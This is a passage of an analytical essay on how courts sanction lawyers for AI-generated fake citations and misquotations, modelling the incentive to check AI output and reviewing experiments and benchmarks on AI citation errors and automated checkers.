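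Two cases with more errors make an even odder comparison, because the more candid lawyer was fined four times as much as the other. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, the lawyer had used ChatGPT to "enhance" his drafts and other AI tools to check them, but did not read the results. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were false. He admitted this, and the court fined him $10,000. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided by a federal appeals court in February 2026, a reply brief contained 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer's first explanation did not mention AI. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Oregon's rates would have produced a fine of at least $21,000 in each case.

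The *Noland* court awarded the opponent no legal fees. According to Kevins's chart, the opponent had neither alerted the court to the errors nor documented its costs. Refusing fees to opponents who stay silent gives them a reason to read briefs carefully, which may make false quotations more likely to be caught.

### Do sanctions track candour and repetition?

Rodriguez considers the courts' approach inconsistent. The best evidence that it is consistent comes from *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026), which reviews 100 recent cases from Charlotin's database involving American lawyers. Feldman found that nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or added new errors after a warning, and much less common after a prompt admission.

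These findings can hold even if fines look inconsistent from case to case, because Feldman measured how often serious consequences followed, not the size of the fines. They fit the harshest cases well. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, the lawyer's brief had 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to NYSBA. He then filed more false citations, including some in his reply to the court's order to explain the first ones. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge imposed sanctions that ended the case in February 2026. In what appears to be the same case, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported in the autumn that the judge had ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the errors. *Couvrette*,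 the Oregon winery case, had almost the same number of errors and also ended in dismissal, after what the judge called a cover-up.

The clearest example of a court punishing repeated errors is *Coomer v. Lindell*, the case against MyPillow's chief executive. The $3,000 fines in 2025 were for a filing with nearly thirty defective citations, according to Vaquill. In 2026 the lead lawyer and his firm had to pay $5,000 for one error, attributing a trial court's decision to an appeals court. A per-error charge would have made the second penalty far smaller than the first, unless the rate rose for repeat offenders.

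Refusing to answer a court can also be expensive. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a set of appeals with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, two lawyers would not answer the court's questions and called its order void. The court fined them $15,000 each and added double costs and their opponents' legal fees, which UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* puts at more than $30,000. According to *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (Mealey's, 2026), an Ohio judge described two lawyers' violations as the most "egregious, inexplicable, and repeated" he had seen, but imposed only $7,500, half of each fine in *Whiting*, along with a contempt finding and a referral for discipline.

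Candour does not reliably protect a lawyer either. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama prison case with five problematic citations, the lawyers admitted using ChatGPT in their first written response. The judge still publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, because she thought reprimands and modest fines had failed to deter others. That reason is unrelated to how the three behaved, and it suggests that a lawyer caught in 2026 may be sanctioned more harshly because earlier sanctions failed.

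Judges also differ on whether to sanction local lawyers for errors in papers that others drafted. Vaquill lists a June 2026 Mississippi case in which the judge fined two local lawyers $1,000 each and disqualified them for not reviewing such papers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covered a Delaware federal case in November 2026 in which the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, and that candour may have spared him.

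Candour and repetition explain much of the difference between a modest fine and the loss of a case, but much less of the difference between one modest sanction and another. They also describe what lawyers do after the mistake. A lawyer deciding whether to read the cases cited in a filing can hope that a prompt confession will reduce the punishment, and that hope slightly weakens the incentive to read them.

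### Sanctions for briefs without fake cases

Some judges have punished errors that a citation lookup would miss. In *United States v. Farris*, a criminal appeal decided in April 2026, every cited case existed. But the court-appointed lawyer had drafted his briefs with a legal research AI tool, and they contained three invented quotations and misstated the holdings of two cases. The court credited his prompt and candid response but still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline, according to Vaquill. In *Parker v. Costco*, a Washington case in Rodriguez's tables, the listed errors were false quotations, inapplicable law and real cases that did not support the brief. The lawyer received a fine, a public reprimand and a disciplinary referral.

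Discretion also lets a court respond to errors that a penalty schedule doesn't list. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court dealt with an appeal brief in a murder case that contained made-up police testimony and nonexistent witnesses. The lawyer had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for discipline, citing his lack of remorse and of concern for his client, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Finding the invented witnesses required comparing the brief with the trial record, because no case database would have exposed them.

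These cases show that judges can punish errors other than fake citations once they know about them, but they give little evidence of how likely such errors are to be detected. Invented witnesses and nonexistent quotations are also gross errors, which are much easier to prove than a slightly overstated holding.

### Referral to regulators in England

English courts rely more on professional regulators. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court considered two cases involving fake citations and referred the lawyers to their regulators. It listed its powers, which range from public admonition and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, and warned that admonition alone was unlikely to be enough. For *Munir*, a later immigration case, Charlotin lists one fabricated and four misrepresented cases, a referral to the regulator, and no monetary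 penalty. Oregon's rates would have produced a $4,500 penalty for the same errors.

A referral to a regulator leaves the punishment undecided for longer than a judge's fine does, so lawyers have even less idea how severely an error will be punished. But a referral threatens their right to practise, and the regulator can investigate how the lawyer and the firm usually work instead of judging a single brief.

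### How widely the sums vary

Fines alone vary less than one would expect from the headlines. In Kevins's chart, 21 of the 34 cases involving lawyers led to a fine. One was a $15,000 fine that a magistrate judge recommended and another judge later modified. In the other 20 cases, the largest fine on any one lawyer ranged from $500 to $10,000, with a median of $2,000, and was $3,000 or less in 15 of them. Rodriguez, who covers only federal Rule 11 cases up to November 2025, found individual penalties between $250 and $7,500.

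Legal fees vary far more, from $1,485 to $85,567.75 among the specific awards that Rodriguez lists. An award's size depends largely on how many hours the opponent spent and whether the court will order payment, and the lawyer who filed the brief can hardly predict either. Vaquill found that the two largest American sums in Charlotin's database were $110,204.38 in *Couvrette* and $85,567.75 in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*. Fees make up 86% of the first and all of the second, so a median of the database's penalty column would mix punishment with compensation.

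The complaint that sanctions are arbitrary is weakest for ordinary fines, because a lawyer caught for the first time can expect a fine of a few thousand dollars at most, and possibly none. But the lawyer cannot foresee whether the court will impose a large fee award, remove them from the case or refer them for discipline.

All these figures come from selected cases: Kevins and a colleague compiled the chart as a teaching aid, and Feldman's sample contains only lawyers who were caught. The evidence about candour also comes largely from judges' opinions. A judge who has decided on a severe sanction has good reason to describe the lawyer's evasions at length, which could make the link between evasion and severity look stronger than it is. Lawyers who hide their errors may also have made worse ones, which could partly explain their harsher sanctions.

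Rodriguez concludes that current sanctions have failed to deter, because cases keep increasing. In Vaquill's count from Charlotin's database, American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. But as in Oregon, growing use of AI could explain the rise, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed.

The figures are least informative about subtle errors. Judges usually announce one sanction for a whole brief, as Kevins did, so we can't separate the penalty for a misrepresented case from the penalty for a fabricated one in the same brief. It is therefore unclear how much of the punishment a lawyer would avoid by removing the fake cases but leaving the real ones unread.

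## How a flat penalty sets the amount of checking

Under a flat penalty, lawyers know in advance what they will be fined for an error if the court finds it, so they can weigh the fine against the cost of checking. A model with a single type of error shows how much checking this produces. It assumes that checkers only want to keep their own costs down. That is too cynical a view of many lawyers, but it isolates the effect of the fine.

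Suppose that the AI gets each citation wrong with probability *p*. The checker spends effort *e*, at a cost of *c(e)*, and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *q(e)*. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use these quantities to study how employers should pay people to correct AI output. A model of fines also needs the detection probability, *d*, and the fine for each error, *F*. The checker pays only if the AI errs, the check misses the error and the enforcer finds it, so the expected cost of one citation is:

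**c(e) + p × (1 − q(e)) × d × F**

More effort raises the cost of checking and lowers the expected fine. The total is lowest when:

**p × d × F × q′(e) = c′(e)**

Here q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is the cost of that effort. The lawyer keeps checking until another minute costs as much as it saves in expected fines. Yin and colleagues assume that each extra minute adds less to the chance of catching an error than the one before and costs at least as much, so beyond some point more checking costs more than it saves. If even the first minute costs more than it saves, the lawyer does not check at all.

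Because *p*, *d* and *F* multiply one another, halving any one of them weakens the incentive by the same amount. A court can raise the fine to offset a low detection probability, but it cannot directly control how often the AI errs.

### A brief with 20 citations

Oregon charges $500 for each fabricated citation. If a brief has 20 citations and the AI's error rate is 6.57%, the brief contains 1.3 errors on average. A lawyer who files it unchecked can expect to pay about $329 if the court finds half of the errors that reach it. At an error rate of 1.23%, the average falls to a quarter of an error and the expected fine to about $62. The two error rates come from measurements discussed below, but the detection probability and the following costs of checking are only illustrations.

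Suppose an hour of checking costs the lawyer $300, or $5 a minute. That is a little less than the $329 in expected fines at the higher error rate and almost five times the $62 at the lower rate. But lawyers can check for part of an hour. Suppose 20 minutes of checking catches 63% of the errors and an hour catches 95%, which fits the formula q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/20) for *t* minutes. At the higher error rate, the first minute saves about $16 in expected fines. The lawyer stops after about 24 minutes, having caught 70% of the errors, because another minute would save less than the $5 it costs. At the lower rate, even the first minute saves only $3, so the lawyer files the brief unchecked.

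The more accurate AI makes less than a fifth as many errors, but the average number that reach the court falls only from 0.40 to 0.25. Under these assumptions, lowering the AI's error rate from 6.57% to 2% would not reduce the errors in filings at all, because the lawyer would use the whole gain to spend less time checking. At an error rate of 1.23%, the court would have to charge about $2,670 for each fabricated citation to restore the 24 minutes of checking, and any charge below about $813 would produce no checking.

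A lawyer who is caught usually loses more than the fine, so *F* should include legal fees, lost clients and the cost of rewriting a struck brief. In *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery case, the fees and costs came to six times the fine. A lawyer who expects losses on that scale will check much more than one who considers only the $500 penalty.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which workers decide whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to verify the result. As in the one-error model, the return on verification is proportional to the AI's error rate, and it grows with what the worker gains from success and loses from failure. But Huang and colleagues also subtract the cost of redoing the work after finding an error. If replacing a fake case takes a lawyer an hour, at $300, and the expected fine for leaving it in is $250, a purely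 self-interested lawyer is better off not knowing the case is fake. If the argument can do without the citation, deleting it would be cheaper than replacing it.

They also proved that tiny differences in people's ability to verify can lead to completely different behaviour. One worker delegates and checks the output, while another who is almost as good at checking delegates and accepts whatever comes back, even though neither has misjudged the AI. The same flat penalty could therefore keep one lawyer checking and have no effect on a colleague. Stronger incentives also don't always leave the institution better off in their model, which counts part of the worker's effort as a cost to the institution.

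### Why better AI weakens the incentive

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the underlying problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because they must work hard to check output that is almost always correct. An organization may then have good reason to delay adopting the AI, trust it completely and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

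If an employer pays a reward *R* for each correct output, the reviewer's effort changes the pay only when the AI makes an error. The reviewer therefore stops adding effort where p × R × q′(e) = c′(e). If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the reward has to be ten times as large to get the same effort. Since nearly all the output is correct, the employer pays this larger reward nearly every time.

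Yin and colleagues proved two general versions of this. Their Theorem 3.1 covers payments that rise linearly with the number of correct outputs, including when the employer checks only a random sample. If workers are indifferent to risk, keeping their effort above a given level requires an expected payment of at least C/p, where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on that level. The required payment therefore grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

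Theorem 3.2 extends the result to any payment rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more correct work. This includes bonuses for a high overall score and payments for agreeing with other reviewers. Under these rules, the minimum for workers indifferent to risk grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 6.57% to 1.23%, 1/p becomes 5.3 times as large, but its logarithm becomes only 1.6 times as large. A better payment rule might therefore cost much less, but under any such rule the minimum still grows as errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues avoid this growth by paying bonuses on sentinel tasks, which are items with a deliberately planted error, because the employer decides how often those occur.

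Both theorems assume that payments cannot be negative, which rules out fines. Their result about incentives still applies to fines, which must grow in proportion to 1/p to keep effort constant, just as rewards must. But their result about expense does not, because a court charges for missed errors, not for correct citations. As the AI improves, the fine rises but the lawyer pays it less often, so the expected total stays the same. In the 20-citation example, a lawyer who checks for 24 minutes pays $100 in expected fines per brief, whether the court charges $500 at an error rate of 6.57% or $2,670 at 1.23%.

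So a court could, in principle, keep lawyers checking at no greater expected cost to them, but the fine for a single error would soon become absurdly large. If one citation in 10,000 were fake, the fine would have to be about $328,500. Many lawyers could not pay that, and few judges would think it proportionate for one careless citation. If the fine were capped at any level, checking would collapse again, because lawyers would put in less effort as the AI improved. An employer who deducts fines from a reviewer's pay has the same problem, because the pay must cover the largest deduction.

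If the expected fine for a missed error equals the harm it does, a lawyer who checks less as the AI improves is doing what is best for everyone. The decline in checking is a problem only where the fine is too low. A $500 fine may be too low. In *Williams*, the Oregon case with six misused authorities, the opponent's recoverable fees came to about $1,340 per authority, while the expected fine in the example is $250. But that is only one case, and it involved harder errors than fabricated citations.

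How much lawyers check also depends on the error rate they expect, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among projects they carry out with AI. Workers who overrate the AI cut their effort too much, and over some range a more capable system makes the combined results worse. When workers underrate it, better AI still helps, but more slowly. Evidence that people adjust their effort in this way comes from a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), where people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

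AI can weaken the incentive even if its error rate stays the same. Based on workplace studies, *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI saves more effort on acceptable work than on careful work. Suppose a careful brief used to take 20 hours and a passable one 15, and AI reduces these to 12 and 2. Cutting corners now saves 10 hours instead of 5, so the penalty for careless work has to double to have the same effect.

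An advantage of a flat penalty is that lawyers can choose how to avoid errors. They can check more, buy a more accurate system or write the brief themselves. If enough of them buy more accurate systems, AI companies may respond by improving accuracy. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) studies how to divide liability between user and manufacturer when the manufacturer chooses both the AI's accuracy and its price. In such a market, *p* depends partly on who is liable for errors.

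### Caps and marginal deterrence

With a pure per-error charge, the twentieth error costs as much as the first, but a cap makes further errors free once the total reaches it. The Oregon court capped the penalty at $10,000 in *Doiban*, so the last $6,500 worth of errors cost the lawyer nothing. At $500 each, 20 detected fabrications would reach that cap, so it should hardly affect a lawyer who expects one or two.

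The lawyer is then like Stigler's thief, who might as well take $5,000. Penalties have to keep rising with the offence to provide what Stigler called *marginal deterrence*, which discourages someone already breaking the law from doing something worse. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991) reaches a similar conclusion about enforcement that can uncover many kinds of offence at once, such as a police patrol. The best penalties are then low for slightly harmful acts, rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the worst acts. Much the same applies to a judge who reads a whole brief and can find many kinds of error in it.

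Lower caps weaken the incentive to check even further. The $500 fines that Oregon's Court of Appeals has imposed on people without lawyers work like a per-error charge capped at one fabricated citation. Suppose that each of the 20 citations in such a person's brief has an even chance of being fake, and that the court has an even chance of finding each fake, all independently. Under the uncapped per-error charge, the expected fine is $2,500, and properly checking ten citations saves $1,250. Under a single $500 fine, checking those ten saves only about $27, because the court will almost certainly find a fake among the other ten. Checking those as well saves the remaining $472. A single fine therefore rewards people who check everything, but gives someone with time for only half the citations little reason to check any.

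There is still an argument for caps. Stigler noted that first-time offenders may have broken the law almost by accident and be unlikely to do so again, which makes heavy penalties unnecessary. A lawyer who cites 20 fake cases after using a chatbot carelessly once has arguably made one mistake, and penalties for each case may add up to far more than is needed to prevent another.

### When a fine becomes a price

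In the model, raising the fine never reduces checking. The best-known evidence that a fine can increase the behaviour it penalises comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents arrived late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pick-ups at ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The six centres removed the fine at the start of week 17.

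Late pick-ups at the six centres roughly doubled, from an average of 8.0 per centre per week before the fine to 16.4 during it. In the last four weeks, after the fine was removed, the average was 18.7. At the four other centres, the average fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then 8.3. The increase took several weeks to develop, as if parents were testing what they could get away with.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine suggested that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, but now they saw it as a service they could buy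 for less than a babysitter's hourly rate. They apparently still saw it that way after the fine was removed.

The information explanation is more worrying for courts. A lawyer who has heard of dismissed cases and disciplinary referrals may be relieved to learn that the fine for a fake citation is $500. But Oregon's courts can still strike a brief, award fees or dismiss an appeal, so the fine is not necessarily the worst that can happen. Parents' lateness in the day-care study was also trivial compared with a fake citation, and parents knew that the staff would notice it. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

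Later laboratory work supports only part of their account. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task they could abandon, though abandoning it left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine proportional to the extra work, but fines made people who cared about others less likely to do the task and more selfish people more likely to do it.

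The people who cared about others also complied more when the fine went to the experimenters instead of the partner, presumably because they no longer felt they were compensating the partner for the extra work. If this applies to lawyers, they may be more inclined to feel they have made up for their carelessness when they pay the opponent's fees than when they pay a fine to the court. But a fee award usually comes with a published opinion describing what the lawyer did wrong, which can hurt the lawyer's professional reputation, a risk that nobody in the experiment faced.

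Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something it forbids. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* explains that a sanction, unlike a price, makes a person's costs jump when they cross into forbidden conduct. Most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so setting the standard in the right place matters more than the exact size of the sanction.

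A charge of $500 for each fake case resembles a price, because it rises with the number of errors and ignores how they happened. The bad-faith finding in *Mata*, for signing a brief after no inquiry, is closer to a sanction, because it separates lawyers who made some inquiry from those who made none. A large jump in the penalty at that line can keep lawyers making some inquiry even when a small change in the error rate would have altered how long they checked under a per-error charge. The contracting paradox still applies, because a judge normally learns that a lawyer did not check only when an error comes to light, and better AI makes that less likely.

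### Experiments on paying people to check

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. Under the formula behind the experiment, accepting the AI's answer is the better choice unless a person's own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of the effort divided by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the effort costs the equivalent of one penny, the reward is six pence and there is no penalty. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then accept the AI's answer even if the AI is right only 64% of the time. With a six-pence penalty for wrong answers, the AI would have to be right about 72% of the time.

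The experiment used bonuses rather than penalties. One group earned six pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third earned three pence, plus a six-pence bonus for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

| Payment | Share of AI answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people outperform the AI |
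|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every image made people far more independent and slightly less accurate, but some of the independence was fake. In 45% of that group's responses, people chose to solve the image themselves and then gave the AI's answer, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Not all of these responses were gaming, because people who honestly solve an easy image will often agree with the AI, but several participants admitted to gaming the bonus for the money. Targeting the bonus worked better, especially on the images where people were more accurate than the AI, but it also made the work more demanding, and people finished fewer images.

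Other experiments found modest effects. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. Overall accuracy did not improve. Accuracy on harder items seemed to, but the gain was barely statistically significant. A bonus with a threshold has the same weakness as a cap, since a rater comfortably above 80% gains nothing from more care. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies, the later of which paid for correct answers to maths questions. Average accuracy was higher with payment in 19 of 27 comparisons (about 14 would be expected by chance), but participants were answering questions with or without a chatbot, not reviewing its work.

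Very small payments may even lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini described another experiment in which people answered 50 IQ questions for a fixed fee. Those who were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

None of these experiments fined people for missing AI errors, so they are indirect evidence about court penalties. People often work harder to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount, and a lawyer risks much more than a few pence. But the experiments do show that the effect of a payment depends heavily on what it rewards. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), a study of misleading images on social media, paid some participants $1 for each post they judged correctly. It paid others $1 for starting a reverse image search, whether or not they looked at the results or judged the post correctly.

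## Which AI errors are cheap to find

A lawyer who cannot find a cited case before filing can delete the citation, but a court has to establish that the case does not exist before it punishes anyone. An error that the checker could have caught in a minute may therefore take the enforcer hours to confirm.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that in Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered fake citations in a filing. The sum probably covers more than the search for the cases, but looking them up before filing would have cost very little.

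The lawyer and the judge both have to read a case to tell whether a citation misrepresents it. But a lawyer in doubt can soften the claim or cite something else, while a judge who wants to punish the lawyer has to be sure that no reasonable reading of the case supports the claim.

Even looking up a case costs some people more than others. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search and the free American ones are incomplete. They contrast this with Canada, where a tribunal said checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free national database.

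### A test of AI checkers

To measure how well AI systems find each type of error, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and inserted errors into half of them. They also added 300 AI-written statements of what real cases had decided and checked each statement by hand. The resulting 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have errors.

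In the main test, each AI model worked as an agent, choosing for itself what to look up next. It could look up citations in CourtListener, Free Law Project's database, read the opinions it found and search the web. It kept a running record of what it had confirmed and had to stop after 30 steps. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8. The table shows each system's *recall*, the share of errors it flagged, on the 390 test excerpts.

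| Error | How the researchers produced it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Cited a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | Combined one real case's name with another's reference | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the right case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquote | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
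| Misrepresented content | Altered what the case decided, or used an AI model's own wrong statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5's overall recall was 84.4% with search tools and 58.2% without them. Its perfect score on nonexistent citations came from examples that were easier to catch than typical AI fabrications, which usually cite real law reports. But it also found every mismatched name, an error that is closer to a convincing fake.

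The 83.2% for misrepresented content probably overstates how well these errors can be detected. Of the 300 AI-written statements, 258 were wrong, so a system that flagged every statement would have been right 86% of the time. In the briefs, the researchers changed the meaning of each holding outright. An agent that catches those changes could still miss a holding that a brief states slightly too broadly.

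GPT-5 took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average, although half the excerpts had two or fewer citations. It spent about a quarter of its steps looking up citations and more than a third searching inside the opinions it had found. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. Whole briefs would take far more work, and the longest one the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations.

Wrong page numbers were hard to find partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Commercial publishers add the official page numbers, so a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could check a citation quickly. Someone relying on free sources may be unable to confirm the same error.

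Missing page numbers are only part of the explanation. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether the page supported the sentence citing it. The models detected 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs.

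In one example, the sentence quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, but the cited page described competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed an invented supporting sentence to the page. About two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed came with a similar invented justification, which could easily persuade a hurried lawyer to leave the error in.

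Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current systems may do better.

### False alarms

*Precision* is the share of a system's flags that point to real errors. The F1 score combines precision with recall, and is high only if both are:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

GPT-5 had a precision of 40.8% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Claude Code had a precision of 76.1%, a recall of 62.8% and an F1 score of 68.8%. At these rates, for every 100 errors, GPT-5 would find 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20.

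A lawyer checking a draft might prefer GPT-5, because they can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes by reading the cited case, while a missed error can cost thousands of dollars. A court screening filings would probably prefer Claude Code, because each false alarm takes up a clerk's time and may end with a judge ordering a lawyer to explain a valid citation.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in real filings. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contain an error. If errors were ten times rarer and GPT-5 still flagged correct citations at the same rate, only about one flag in 20 would be right. A court would then need someone to confirm every flag before charging a flat penalty.

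Existence checks can raise false alarms too. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup tool could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), the measured rate of invented citations in AI-written legal text was initially 15% to 21%. It fell to 0.1% to 1.1% for the same text after the researchers rebuilt their reference database from the same national registry ten weeks later. A court that had fined people for every failed lookup in the original database would have fined them mostly for gaps in that database. But a clerk can resolve a failed lookup by finding the case elsewhere, without interpreting it.

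Disputes over what a page supports are harder to resolve. Three legal analysts with litigation experience agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Stricter instructions helped the models only modestly. On court opinions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of wrong pages with them, up from 55.5%, but it also flagged 16.9% of correct citations, up from 11.6%.

The main expense in using a machine to check case citations is the person who has to read the case and decide whether the machine is right. The models that Demir tested could answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided for less than a dollar. But when none of the listed answers was right, they still picked one between 30% and 86% of the time. The most cautious model also answered "none of these" to 26% of the questions where the right answer was listed.

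### Real cases with false quotations

Every authority cited by the defence lawyer in *United States v. Farris* (2026) existed, so checking only for existence would have flagged none of them. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the criminal appeal. According to its opinion, the judges' first clue was the name of the file containing his main brief, "CoCounsel Skill Results", which refers to Westlaw's AI tool.

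The judges then found three quotations that do not appear in the cited sources. They searched for similar words elsewhere and found none. The lawyer could have caught all three with a word search. He could also have quickly caught one of the two misrepresented cases. His brief claimed that *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentence increase for a defendant's role in a crime, but the court had upheld the increase.

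The other case, *United States v. Anthony*, required more reading. The court did overturn a sentence increase, so someone who checked only the outcome would have found no error. The brief said this was for lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone. In fact, he had conceded that he was a supervisor, and the court ruled for him on a narrow point about how to count for the increase.

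The lawyer told the court that he had spent six hours adding to the AI's draft of the main brief. He evidently worked on the draft, but he did not compare it with its sources.

The court ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain any discrepancies, which moved some of the work of checking back to him. The court still described "a significant use of judicial resources", and the client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The opinion mentions no objection from the prosecution. If the original lawyer had renamed the file, the judges would have lost their first clue. They might have noticed anyway, since both misrepresented decisions came from their own court.

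In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case similar to *Farris*, a federal court publicly reprimanded a former government lawyer for an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings.

### How often AI models invent citations

The error rates in the earlier example of a 20-citation brief come from a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues. They modelled 92 requests for legal documents on real filings with AI errors and gave the same requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. They checked more than 8,000 case citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. All eight models had been the default for free users, so they are roughly what a person without a lawyer would have used.

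The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, which made them harder to verify.

These rates cover only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, not misrepresented authority, so a model could score 0% while misdescribing every case it cites. The rates are therefore a lower limit on the errors in a draft and don't show whether subtle errors became more or less common as the models changed.

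The best 2026 models may hardly ever invent citations. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from decided Thai court cases. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 statute sections without inventing any. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of the 3,692 it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The weakest model, a small one that anyone can download, invented 53% of its citations.

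Wrong citations to Thai statutes are, in one respect, harder to catch than wrong citations to American cases. The sections of a statute are numbered in order, so a wrong number will often match a real section. A wrong case citation is more likely to lead nowhere or to a case with a different name.

No lookup can find the kind of mistake that the top models still made. The commercial models disagreed with the court's verdict in 8% to 28% of their answers even when Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave them the statute sections the court had relied on. Some of those answers may have been defensible, but the results suggest that models can nearly stop inventing law and still misapply it.

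AI has not improved this much everywhere. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages they named, no better than the best model of 2024. Most of these models were smaller or older than the leaders in the Thai test, which may explain part of the difference.

### Has the mix of errors changed?

If AI models invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, misrepresented authority should make up a growing share of the errors in court filings. Charlotin's database is the obvious place to look for this shift, but nobody appears to have published a year-by-year breakdown of its error types.

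The available figures don't show whether the share of misrepresentation cases rose or fell in 2026. Demir counted 933 misrepresentation cases out of 2,203. Of the 2,203, 939 were from before 2026 and 1,264 were from 2026. A rise in the share from roughly 30% to 52% would fit these totals, and so would a fall from roughly 55% to 33%.

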